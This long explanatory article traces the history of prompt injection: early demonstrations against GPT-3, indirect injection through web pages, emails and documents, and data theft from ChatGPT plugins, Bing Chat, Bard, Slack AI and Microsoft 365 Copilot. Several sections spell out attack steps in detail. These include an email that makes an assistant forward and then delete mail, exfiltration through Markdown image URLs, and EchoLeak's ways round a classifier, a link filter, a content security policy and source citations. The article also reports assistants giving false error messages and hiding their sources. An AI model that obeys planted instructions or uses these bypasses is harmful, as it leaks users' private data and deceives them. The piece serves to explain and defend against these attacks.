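# How tool use turned prompt injection from a chatbot nuisance into a route to data theft and unauthorized actions

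## What is prompt injection, and why was it first treated as a nuisance?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An attacker puts instructions in text that the developer meant the model only to process, and the model follows them. The attack became widely known in September 2022, when people used it to make a translation prompt and a Twitter bot produce nonsense. Developers have since connected models to web browsers, email accounts and company files, so attackers can now use the same flaw to steal data and trigger unauthorized actions.

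### One context for everything

At each step, a model works from a single block of text called its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's words and any documents the software has fetched, one after another. A developer can therefore build a simple application by joining pieces of text. For a translation tool, the developer writes an instruction to translate into French, and the software adds the user's text and sends both to the model. This simplicity is a large part of why so many people started building these tools.

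In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that text typed by a user could override a developer's instructions. Goodside was using GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020 and that other companies could pay to build into their products. The British developer Simon Willison (2022) reproduced the exchange in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The developer's instructions told GPT-3 to translate the user's text, but Goodside entered an order to ignore those instructions and answer with a taunt, and GPT-3 returned "Haha pwned!!" Goodside then added a warning to the developer's instructions that the text might try to trick the model and that it should translate the text anyway, but GPT-3 returned the same taunt.

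A human translator who got that page would translate the order rather than obey it, because the job came from the client. A model has no such reliable way to separate the client's instructions from the page's text. Before any text reaches it, software converts the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words and parts of words. A May 2023 post in Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), a collected series of blog posts, explains that any difference between instructions and user input disappears into one sequence of integers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the inside of a model as "only ever 'next token'" and concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate the attack.

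Developers try to mark the boundary between instructions and untrusted text. An early recommendation, from a 2023 training course that OpenAI helped produce, was to put special characters around the untrusted text. Willison left those characters in place and still got a summarizing prompt to produce a poem about a panda. Newer models use built-in labels that show whether each passage came from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool, and they are trained to give each label a different weight. The labels have some effect, but they don't reliably stop a model from following instructions in untrusted text.

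The best evidence on this point comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The researchers trained a classifier to identify, from a model's internal activations, which speaker the model was treating as the source of a passage. They trained it on identical web text under different labels, so it could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested it on text that was written like a user's request but labeled as tool output. In one model, the classifier scored this text as about 88 percent user and 9 percent tool. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text, which an attacker controls.

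The weakness is hard to separate from what makes the models useful. People pay for software that follows instructions written in plain English, and Willison remarked in October 2023 that models need to "stay gullible" for that reason. In *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), Jeremy McHugh, chief executive of the AI security company Preamble, blames the training that OpenAI introduced with its InstructGPT models in January 2022. McHugh argues that earlier models merely continued a text, so there was little to hijack until OpenAI trained models to carry out requests.

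### The discovery, and the first victims

Preamble has the earliest dated record of the attack. While testing GPT-3 in the spring of 2022, its team found that a short typed command could override the instructions above it. In one trial, the researchers gave the model a list of sentences to mark true or false, then added a line telling it to mark a sentence about a banana false regardless of earlier instructions. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces Preamble's private report to OpenAI of 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. McHugh called the flaw "command injection". Preamble held off publishing because it judged the attack too easy to carry out, and in the meantime wrote a white paper and filed for patents on mitigations.

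Preamble released the correspondence on 22 September 2022, after the attack had become public. Jon Cefalu, the Preamble researcher who claims the discovery, explained the decision in a comment on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog post *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). Preamble sells protection against prompt injection and has an obvious interest in having been first. But *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events, with Cefalu's report in May and Goodside's public posts in September.

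Willison named the attack on 12 September, the day after Goodside's first posts, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had already used the term on 13 May 2022, asking whether a "prompt-injection attack" could make a service built on GPT-3 repeat its original instructions. Willison (2025) credited that user with the term.

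Within days, a Twitter bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that collected remote job offers, became the first well-known victim. The bot used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. Each tweet went into the bot's context next to its instructions, so anyone who mentioned remote work could give it orders. Starting on 15 September 2022, people got it to take responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. They also got it to print its own instructions, which were to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work in the 'we' form".

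Hundreds of people joined in, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), and the bot soon shut down. The joke spread because the attack took no skill. Anyone could copy a tweet that had worked and change the punchline. Willison's *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), written the next day, was already more serious in tone. Willison knew how to beat the older injection attacks but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection", and he doubted that any amount of automated testing could show a prompt to be safe.

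Sixteen months later, the customer-service chatbot of the UK parcel company DPD became a well-known example. Ashley Beauchamp, a frustrated customer, was getting no help from it and began asking it for other things. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reprints the post of 18 January 2024 in which Beauchamp shared the results. The bot had sworn on request, written a haiku about a "useless chatbot that can't help you" and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the chat.

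### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The DPD episode may not count as prompt injection. Beauchamp's text did override whatever the company wanted its bot to talk about, as a prompt injection would, but getting a chatbot to swear is closer to a jailbreak, a user's attempt to make a model break its own content rules. Journalists rarely distinguished between the two, and neither did many of the people building these products.

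In a March 2024 post, Willison distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking, which targets the safety training inside a model. Prompt injection targets an application, and it requires a developer's trusted text and someone else's untrusted text in the same context. Coaxing a napalm recipe out of a bare chatbot is jailbreaking, because there are no developer's instructions to override. An email that gets an assistant to forward its owner's messages is an injection, even if it contains nothing a content filter would flag. An injection can also serve as a jailbreak, because many products enforce their content rules through the developer's instructions.

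Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking matters partly because the two have different victims. In a jailbreak the user gets what they asked for, and the usual damage is an embarrassing output that the user then posts, which Willison calls a "screenshot attack". People who thought of prompt injection in those terms saw it as a dispute about censorship. Willison describes meeting developers who dismissed the subject because they wanted models without safety filters and took any talk of protection as a demand for more of them. This is one observer's report, and nobody seems to have counted such developers, but the explanation is plausible. The confusion also leads to bad purchases, because a detector trained on known jailbreaks will block a request for napalm instructions but let through a polite request to forward the sales figures.

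Specialists made the same mistake. Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a large public competition in attacking models, admits in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He also says he found no agreed definitions when writing the competition's paper. Usage still varies. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of AI threats, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison's narrower usage is more helpful for following what happened after 2022, because the danger grew in applications built on the models.

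### Why a bot that only writes text could do little harm

The early calm came partly from confusion, but there was also a decent argument for it. If an application can only return text, the person reading the text is the person who typed the trick, and the context contains nothing secret, then the attacker has in effect only made the model say something silly to the person who tricked it. A screenshot may embarrass the company. The company's prompt may also leak, since users can often get the model to repeat the wording of its instructions.

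Prompt leaks worried people at first. In September 2022, Willison thought a carefully written prompt might be a startup's competitive advantage, and demonstrated a leak on the translation example. By April 2023, in *Prompt injection* (2023), Willison advised treating prompts as public and not wasting time hiding them. After making a translation prompt answer in the English of an eighteenth-century pirate, Willison conceded that "For some applications, it doesn't really matter." A trick like that is not a serious problem if the application shows its output only to the sender.

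McHugh agrees about the early period, which carries some weight given what Preamble sells. The models of 2022 had no tools, memory or internet connection, and McHugh's retrospective describes the impact of an injection at the time as "minimal". People who called prompt injection a nuisance in 2022 were therefore broadly right about the products of the time. Their mistake was to assume that the attack itself was minor, when its impact depended on what those products could reach. Willison qualifies his concession in the same way, warning that the curiosity becomes dangerous once an application can run searches, send requests or execute code.

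Even for bots that only write, the argument fails when someone other than the sender reads the output. Remoteli.io's bot posted publicly under the company's name, so a stranger's joke accusing a senator appeared as the company's own statement. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that some of the posts broke Twitter's rules and could have lost the company its account. Preamble's banana test suggests a less visible form of the problem. One mislabeled sentence is trivial, but McHugh's team was thinking of social networks that use such labels to decide what people see, and of armed forces that might one day sort information the same way.

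Money can be at stake too. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, mentions that someone tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling them a car for $1. One tribunal has held a company responsible for what its chatbot said, though the case involved no attack. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy full-price tickets and claim a bereavement refund afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected that argument. A customer who had tricked the chatbot into making the promise would presumably have a much weaker claim than Moffatt did.

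Indirect prompt injection lets an attacker manipulate a bot without talking to it, by hiding instructions in something the bot will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text asking for approval, and a recruiter who sees only the favourable score. In early 2023, the academic Mark Riedl tried a harmless version by adding a line of white text on a white background to a profile page. Microsoft's Bing, whose chat feature read web pages to answer questions, then described Riedl as an expert on time travel.

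## How does text planted in a web page or email become an action?

Mark Riedl's hidden line changed only what Bing wrote about him. The same trick can forward an email or delete a file once a developer gives the model tools, which are operations, such as searching a mailbox, that other software can run for it. The model still produces only text, but the software around it treats some of that text as commands and carries them out.

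### The tool-call loop

To let a model use tools, a developer puts each tool's name, purpose and required inputs in the model's context. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tools. It reads the tool's name and inputs from the model's output, performs the operation, and sends the model a new request containing the whole conversation so far plus the result. The model generates its next step from all of that. If the step contains another call, the harness repeats the cycle, and the loop usually ends when the model writes an answer instead. OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model writes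 a call for the temperature, the developer's code returns 25 degrees, and the model receives the question, the call and the result together before it replies.

An agent is a model that works through this loop towards a goal, with little or no review of each step. Developers can add a review where their harness sits between the model's request and the operation, but some tools run outside the harness. Anthropic runs web searches and page fetches on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several of them before the developer's software gets a response. By then the model has already read the pages and acted on their contents, at least by choosing the next search.

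The result of each tool call goes into the same context as the instructions. In Anthropic's format, it arrives in a message with the user's role, inside a block marked as a tool result. Early systems used cruder formats. In March 2023, Justin Alvey showed a prototype voice assistant that searched Alvey's email and sent dictated replies. The prompt Alvey shared, which Willison reproduced, taught the model about tools with an example in which the output of a mail search appeared on a line labeled as the user's.

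The harness also needs permission to do anything useful, so the user grants it access to an account, typically by logging in once. The mail service then checks whether the account may perform an operation, but it cannot check whether the instruction came from the user or from planted text.

### One planted email, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "summarize my unread mail", and the assistant has tools to search, send and delete messages. One of the five unread messages is from a stranger and contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outside address, then delete them and the stranger's message. Willison imagined an instruction like this for Alvey's prototype.

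1. The harness sends the model the user's request, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the mail tools.
2. The model writes a call to fetch the unread messages.
3. The harness runs the call with the user's credentials, and the mail service returns all five messages.
4. The harness adds the five messages to the context. **The attacker's text enters here**, although the user has not opened the stranger's message.
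5. The model generates its next step from the whole context. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it writes a call to forward three emails.
6. The harness runs that call with the same credentials. **The attacker misuses the user's authority here.** The mail service accepts the call because the account's owner is entitled to send mail.
7. The harness returns a confirmation, the model writes calls to delete the evidence, and it finally produces a summary of the other four messages, which may be all the user ever sees.

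Ordinary security checks have little to detect because the attacker stole no password and installed no program, and every tool call was correctly formatted and within the account's permissions. The developer assumed that the model would treat the messages as material to summarize and that any call it wrote would serve the user's request, but nothing in the harness enforces this.

The outcome depends heavily on which tools the assistant has. If it can't send or delete emails, it might still produce a false summary, but the attacker would need another way to get the emails out.

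### The confused deputy

Security engineers already used the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it saved statistics about its use. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare kept its billing records in the compiler's directory, and one customer gave the billing file's name. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

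Hardy looked for the faulty code and could not find any. The code that produced debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but it "became wrong" when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The same thing has happened to email assistants. Software that summarizes strangers' messages for their recipient is fairly safe, but if the developer later adds a tool for sending mail, the unchanged summarizing code becomes part of a route to theft.

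Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer but could not state whose it was using for a given file. His solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler then uses Tymshare's token to write the statistics and the customer's token to write the debugging output, and the customer has no token for the billing file.

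This works for a compiler because its programmers know whom each line of code acts for. In a language model, the user's request and the stranger's sentence both influence the next token, and the resulting tool call carries no record of which prompted it. David C therefore proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in attacks on agents. They want systems to track who authorized each action and which untrusted content influenced it. The model can't be relied on to keep that record, so other software would have to.

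David C also relays a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the example above, the assistant would lose its power to forward and delete the user's mail once it read the stranger's message. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop an assistant from reading a customer's complaint and forwarding it to a colleague, which is the kind of task people want an email assistant to do.

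### An attacker outside the conversation

The Tymshare customer had to use the compiler, but the attacker in the email example never uses the assistant. Willison credits the term "indirect prompt injection" to Kai Greshake and colleagues, who described this kind of attack in February 2023. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake's team considered attacks in which that person is the victim.

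The team described how an attacker can put the text on a public page that a search will bring up, email it to someone whose assistant processes mail, or talk a user into pasting it. The attacker can also hide it, for example in a part of a web page that browsers don't display, or in an encoding that people can't read at a glance. The planted text can be short. In one test, the team hid a comment in the source of a Wikipedia article about Albert Einstein. The comment directed the model to search for a keyword that led to a second, longer set of instructions, and the model then gave Einstein's date of birth in a pirate accent.

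Greshake's team sorted the harms that planted text could cause into theft of information, fraud, intrusion (where the attacker keeps control of the assistant or uses its tools), the spread of malware or of the injection itself, manipulated answers, and attacks that stop the assistant from working. Most of these have counterparts in ordinary computer crime.

The first demonstrations used a model from the GPT-3 family inside small applications the team had built. An expanded version of the work added GPT-4 applications and Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar in the Edge browser could read the open page. To avoid exposing anyone else, the researchers opened pages containing planted instructions that were stored on their own computers. One page made Bing try to get the user's name and pass it to the attacker through a deceptive link. Another made it deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.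 A third contained an instruction not to use The New York Times as a source. In one session, Bing went beyond that instruction and cited a report that the newspaper had lost its verified badge on Twitter as evidence that it had lost its credibility.

The team's own applications had more tools, so attacks on them could do more. An email containing a party invitation and planted instructions caused an assistant to open the address book and send the same message, instructions included, to all three contacts. In another test, an assistant saved part of an injection in its long-term notes. After the researchers reset it and asked about the previous conversation, it read the notes and came under the attacker's control again. The team also tried GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Text planted in one open file altered its suggestions in another, but the effect was much weaker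 in larger programs.

The researchers showed that these attacks were possible but reported no success rates. They left measurement to later work, partly because the outcome depends on what the user asks and how the conversation unfolds. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, or to ChatGPT's plugins, so they could only argue that the attacks would work there too. Their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to make the point, which suggests that the attacks were easy.

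The predictions have held up well. Willison made a ChatGPT plugin leak data through a link in April 2023. Later, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed data theft without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a laboratory worm that combined persistence with self-replication. The worm, named Morris-II after the internet worm of 1988, targeted an email assistant that stored incoming messages in a database and retrieved the most relevant ones whenever it drafted a reply. An attacker's email entered the database and could be retrieved days later as context for an unrelated message. The injection in it then made the model copy private details from other emails into the draft, along with the injection itself. The recipient's assistant stored that email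 in turn. In tests on real emails from Enron, the worm compromised a new assistant about once for every five emails the model wrote. Cohen and colleagues attacked only an application they had written themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often the worm would succeed against commercial products.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed similar "self-replicating prompt injections" in its own models. They had appeared in June while it was training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model trained to write attacks. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade publication's report, describes the simplest case. A user asks an assistant to answer a personal trainer's email and book a session for Thursday. Hidden text in the email asks for a reply in Spanish that quotes the whole message, with a plausible excuse about scheduling software. The assistant complies, so its reply contains the injection. In a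 more destructive case, a fake system warning in a dataset got a model to delete the report it had been asked to write and copy the attack into a file. The worm that Greshake's team sketched in 2023 therefore works against much newer models, although Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls.

### Chance times harm

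Tools changed who the attacker can be, and they also changed how much an attack can cost. A rough way to put the two parts of the risk together is:

*risk of an injection = chance that the model complies × harm that its permissions allow*

Training mainly affects how likely a model is to act on planted text, while the developer's choice of tools and accounts mainly affects how much harm that action can do. To estimate the harm, David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

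The expected loss from prompt injection can rise even as models get better at resisting it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an old chatbot falls for 60 percent of injections, and the worst result is an embarrassment that costs its owner $100. The expected cost of an attempt is $60. Its successor falls for only 10 percent, but it can read and send the company's email, and a leak would cost $100,000. The expected cost of an attempt is now $10,000, more than 160 times higher, although the successor falls for one-sixth as many injections.

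The sixfold drop is realistic. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections, which are typed straight to the model. The growth in permissions is also realistic. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent in the company's Atlas browser that can click and type on web pages "just as you would", and notes that a more helpful agent is also a more valuable target.

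The formula covers a single attempt, but attackers can send many emails for free. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 percent on resisting indirect injections in OpenAI's tests and 99.99 percent on resisting direct ones. If that meant a failure rate of 2.87 percent on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores a message once will probably ignore a near copy. But attackers can improve their odds by changing the wording after a failure.

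The chance that an injection succeeds and the harm it would do are partly linked. A request to quote an email in a reply looks routine, so a model may well follow it more readily than a request to send the payroll to a stranger. Greater capability can also help the attacker as well as the user. Greshake's team found that its GPT-3-era model often lost track of a complicated attack halfway through, and argued that better models would follow the attacker's instructions better too. Training can offset this, and the test scores suggest that it has, though OpenAI still describes robustness to such attacks as a "hard, open problem".

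A developer cannot know in advance how likely a model is to obey planted instructions, because that depends on attacks nobody has written yet. The developer does know what the system is permitted to do, having written the list of permissions. David C therefore advises using ordinary software to limit what the system can do and, if the remaining risk is still too high, considering that the job may not suit a language model.

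## How did plugins and email access turn it into data theft?

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI began adding plugins to ChatGPT, which let the chatbot call outside services such as travel sites, databases and mail accounts. On 14 April, Willison published the warning about applications with tools, in which he called prompt injection "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". One scenario in the post was the planted email to Alvey's voice assistant, and another needed two plugins.

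Willison had written a plugin that let ChatGPT answer questions from a database by running queries in SQL, the standard database language. A user might install it alongside a plugin that reads email. A stranger could then send the user an email telling ChatGPT to look up ten customers' email addresses, put them into a web address on the stranger's site, and show that address as an inviting link. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, they see a link for viewing the company's most valuable customers and click it, which sends the email addresses to the stranger. Willison demonstrated the attack against the real database plugin, but the email plugin was hypothetical.

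The attack can work even if neither plugin has a bug. The developer of a database plugin can check that it returns the right rows to the right user, but can't know what other text will reach the model in the same conversation. Ten plugins can form 45 pairs, and Willison was most worried about this "exploding variety of combinations". OpenAI kept its own browsing and code-running modes apart from the plugins, presumably as a precaution. But other companies could offer plugins that read web pages, and one, WebPilot, was used in the first working theft.

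### From a flight search to a stolen email

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had been planting text where chatbots would read it. The results were mostly jokes, such as a chatbot tricking its user into watching a Rick Astley video. Then Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page that contained a request to look for flights. ChatGPT called the travel company Expedia's plugin and ran the search without further input from the user. *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger's first post about the attack, proposed calling it "Cross Plugin Request Forgery".

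The flight search only wasted a little time, but it showed that text fetched by one plugin could trigger another. A grocery plugin could have been made to place an order the same way. Rehberger then looked for a plugin with access to private data and found Zapier, a service that links other applications. Once a user installed its plugin, logged in and granted access, ChatGPT could read the user's mail, files and workplace messages.

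Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the attack that followed, in May 2023. The victim asks ChatGPT to open a web page, and WebPilot returns the page's text, including the planted instructions. ChatGPT follows them and calls Zapier to fetch the victim's latest email. It summarizes the email in 20 words, encodes the summary for use in a web address, and adds it to the end of an address on the attacker's server. It then calls WebPilot again to open that address. The server logs every address requested, so the attacker can read the summary in the log.

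The malicious instructions came in through WebPilot, and the private mail went out through it. To fetch a page, a browser or plugin must send the page's address to the server. Here the model had written an address that contained private mail, so requesting the page sent the mail too. A developer could reasonably class opening a page as harmless because it looks like reading, but a tool that fetches information can also give it away.

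Rehberger tested the instructions inside an ordinary web page because anyone who controls some of its text, such as a commenter, could plant them. ChatGPT sometimes asked permission, so the instructions included a line to discourage it from doing so. Willison (2023) called this the first working proof of concept he had seen of data theft through ChatGPT plugins, and noted that ChatGPT announced its steps in the chat as it went. An attentive victim could have read what was happening, though probably too late to stop it. Rehberger gave no figure for how often the attack worked.

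Zapier quickly responded by adding a confirmation step that the user has to complete while logged in. If approval only required clicking a link in the chat, the planted text could include an instruction for ChatGPT to open that link too.

This protected only Zapier's users. Rehberger (2023) described another plugin, Chat with Code, in the December talk *New Important Instructions*. A hostile page could use the plugin to make a victim's private code repositories public. OpenAI removed it and added a store policy requiring user confirmation, but Rehberger found many plugins in the store were still vulnerable.

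### How a picture carries data out

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, had already found a way to leak a ChatGPT conversation with no plugin at all.

ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, a notation that its web page turns into headings, links and pictures. Markdown identifies a picture by its web address. The user's browser automatically requests the image from that address, and the owner of the server can log the request. If an injection gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with the user's last question, the browser sends the question to the attacker as soon as it displays the answer. The server can return a transparent image one pixel wide, so the user sees nothing unusual.

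A link can carry data in the same way, but usually someone has to click it. Some chat programs fetch links automatically to show a preview, and in those programs a link leaks data as easily as an image does.

Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack that begins when a victim copies text from a hostile website. A script on the site adds instructions to the copied text, and the victim pastes everything into ChatGPT without rereading it. The instructions make ChatGPT end its answer with an invisible image whose address contains something from the chat. They can also ask for such an image in every later answer, so the attacker keeps receiving the victim's questions. In one test, after ChatGPT corrected a few lines of login code, Samoilenko's server received the code, including its dummy password.

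Samoilenko was frank about how unreliable this was. ChatGPT's answers vary at random, so the same text might work once and then fail. The topic of the conversation made a difference, and so did the position of the instructions in the pasted text. It was easy to extract earlier questions or code but very difficult to extract passwords or access keys by asking for them. (The dummy password presumably got through because it was part of the code.)

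Rehberger found the image leak independently a few days later, in early April, and showed that it could work without the victim pasting anything. The instructions could arrive during normal use, through a plugin that read web pages or video transcripts. In his test, ChatGPT sent out a made-up secret that the user had typed earlier in the chat. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. After some discussion, OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and it planned no changes.

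OpenAI was right that it was a feature, but displaying a reply isn't harmless when it includes a network request to an address that the model chose. This also weakens the early argument that a bot which only returns text can do little harm. If the program displaying the text loads images from any address, the bot can send data out of the system, even though no developer gave it a tool for sending anything.

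### The same leak, product after product

Rehberger had reported the same leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how a comment or advertisement on a web page could get the chatbot to send out other text from that page, including a secret further down. The image appeared only after two more exchanges with the user, who by then had little reason to connect it with anything on the page. Microsoft's fix, which arrived in June, relied at least partly on a content security policy, a rule that tells the browser where a web page may load things from. The policy's allowlist, its list of permitted destinations, contained only a few of Microsoft's own addresses.

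Google already had such a policy for its chatbot, Bard, when it gave Bard access to users' mail and documents later in 2023. Rehberger got past it with a script hosted on Google's own domain, which the policy allowed. The instructions were in a Google document, which an attacker can share with a stranger who never asked for it. Rehberger reported this on 19 September, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, the policy had not changed and images still loaded, so Google had probably begun filtering out image addresses that contained data.

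In November 2023, Kai Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor told Writer.com, which sells AI writing tools to businesses, that a web page could make its assistant leak a customer's private files through an image. According to Willison, Writer replied that it did not consider this a security issue because real customer accounts had no access to websites. The leak appeared to be fixed within two weeks of that reply.

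PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, from August 2024, describes an attack on the workplace messaging service Slack. A developer has saved an API key, a password for software, in a private channel. The attacker has an account in the same workspace but can't see that channel, so they create a public channel with no other members and post instructions in it. When the developer later asks Slack's assistant for the key, the assistant retrieves both messages, because it searches public channels whether or not the user has joined them. It replies with a false error message and a link to log in again. The link contains the key, and clicking it sends the key to the attacker. The reply cites only the developer's private channel as its source, so nothing in it points to the attacker's message.

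Slack reviewed the report and called the evidence insufficient, explaining that any member may read public channels, so this was "intended behavior". Slack was right about who could read the attacker's message, but the stolen key was in a channel the attacker couldn't read. Slack's access rules had worked properly for each message on its own, but they didn't cover a model reading two messages together and acting on one using the contents of the other. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

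Willison kept a running list of such cases, which by August 2024 also included Amazon Q, Google's NotebookLM and AI Studio, and GitHub Copilot Chat. The fixes were similar. GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from showing images from untrusted domains, and Amazon stopped Q from producing links at all. These changes closed the channel for leaking data, but as far as outsiders could tell, the models were as likely as before to follow planted text.

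This order of work was sensible because a rule about which images a browser may load is ordinary software, and it blocks a forbidden address every time, however persuasive the injection. Nobody could guarantee that the model would resist every injection. But the rule covers only one channel in one product. An attacker who can no longer steal the conversation can still make the assistant give false answers, and the next feature that makes a network request may let attackers steal conversations again.

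ChatGPT shows how long such a leak can last. Rehberger's talk listed the status of seven products in November 2023. Six were marked as fixed, including Bing Chat, Bard and Anthropic's Claude, and ChatGPT was marked "won't fix". That December, OpenAI added a check that judged whether an image address was safe before the page loaded it. Willison (2023) called this "half-baked", since it still allowed some outside images, and the iPhone app didn't have it yet. Rehberger reported ways around the check in October 2024. By the time of Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, OpenAI had known of the root cause for more than two years. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had gained access to users' past conversations, so the leak could now expose far more than the current chat.

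### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and puts the most relevant passages into the model's context. Only people inside the organization can use it, but in early 2024 Rehberger showed Microsoft that a malicious email or shared document could make it leak a user's emails and other personal information. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the attack.

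A year later, researchers at Aim Security found a version that needed no click from the victim. They named it EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker sends an employee one email. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material, and its answer causes the employee's browser to send some of that material to the attacker.

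The attack works only if Copilot retrieves the email when answering a user's question. Its search engine looks for passages close in meaning to the question, so a short email on one subject would rarely match. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the team therefore wrote a long email with sections on many common office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia does not report how often.

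Four of Microsoft's safeguards stood in the way, and the researchers found a gap in each of them.

The first was a classifier, a separate model trained to spot injections before they reached Copilot. The email never mentioned Copilot or AI, and its instructions read as if they were for the employee. An attack worded this way is hard to tell apart from an ordinary request for a colleague to gather some information.

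The next was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. A Markdown link usually has its address right after the link's text, but it can instead have a short label there and the address elsewhere in the document, like a footnote. Microsoft's filter recognized only the usual style, so Copilot could still show a footnote-style link whose address contained confidential data, and one click was enough to steal that data. Images can use the footnote style as well, and the browser loads them without a click.

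Microsoft had also set a content security policy, so the browser refused to load images from the attacker's server. The researchers went through the permitted addresses and found a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address it received. An image request to that service was allowed, and the service passed the data on. (They had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation.)

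Finally, Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The email included a request not to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the citations.

The attacker didn't have to know what secrets the company had, because the instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation," meaning that text from outside the organization directs the model to data from inside it. The security principle of least privilege gives each part of a system only the access it needs, so a stranger's email should have no influence over internal files. None of the four safeguards enforced that. They checked the wording of the email, the form of the link, the image's host and the list of sources, and the researchers only had to find a version of each that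 would pass.

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither Microsoft nor Aim knew of any customer who had been attacked.

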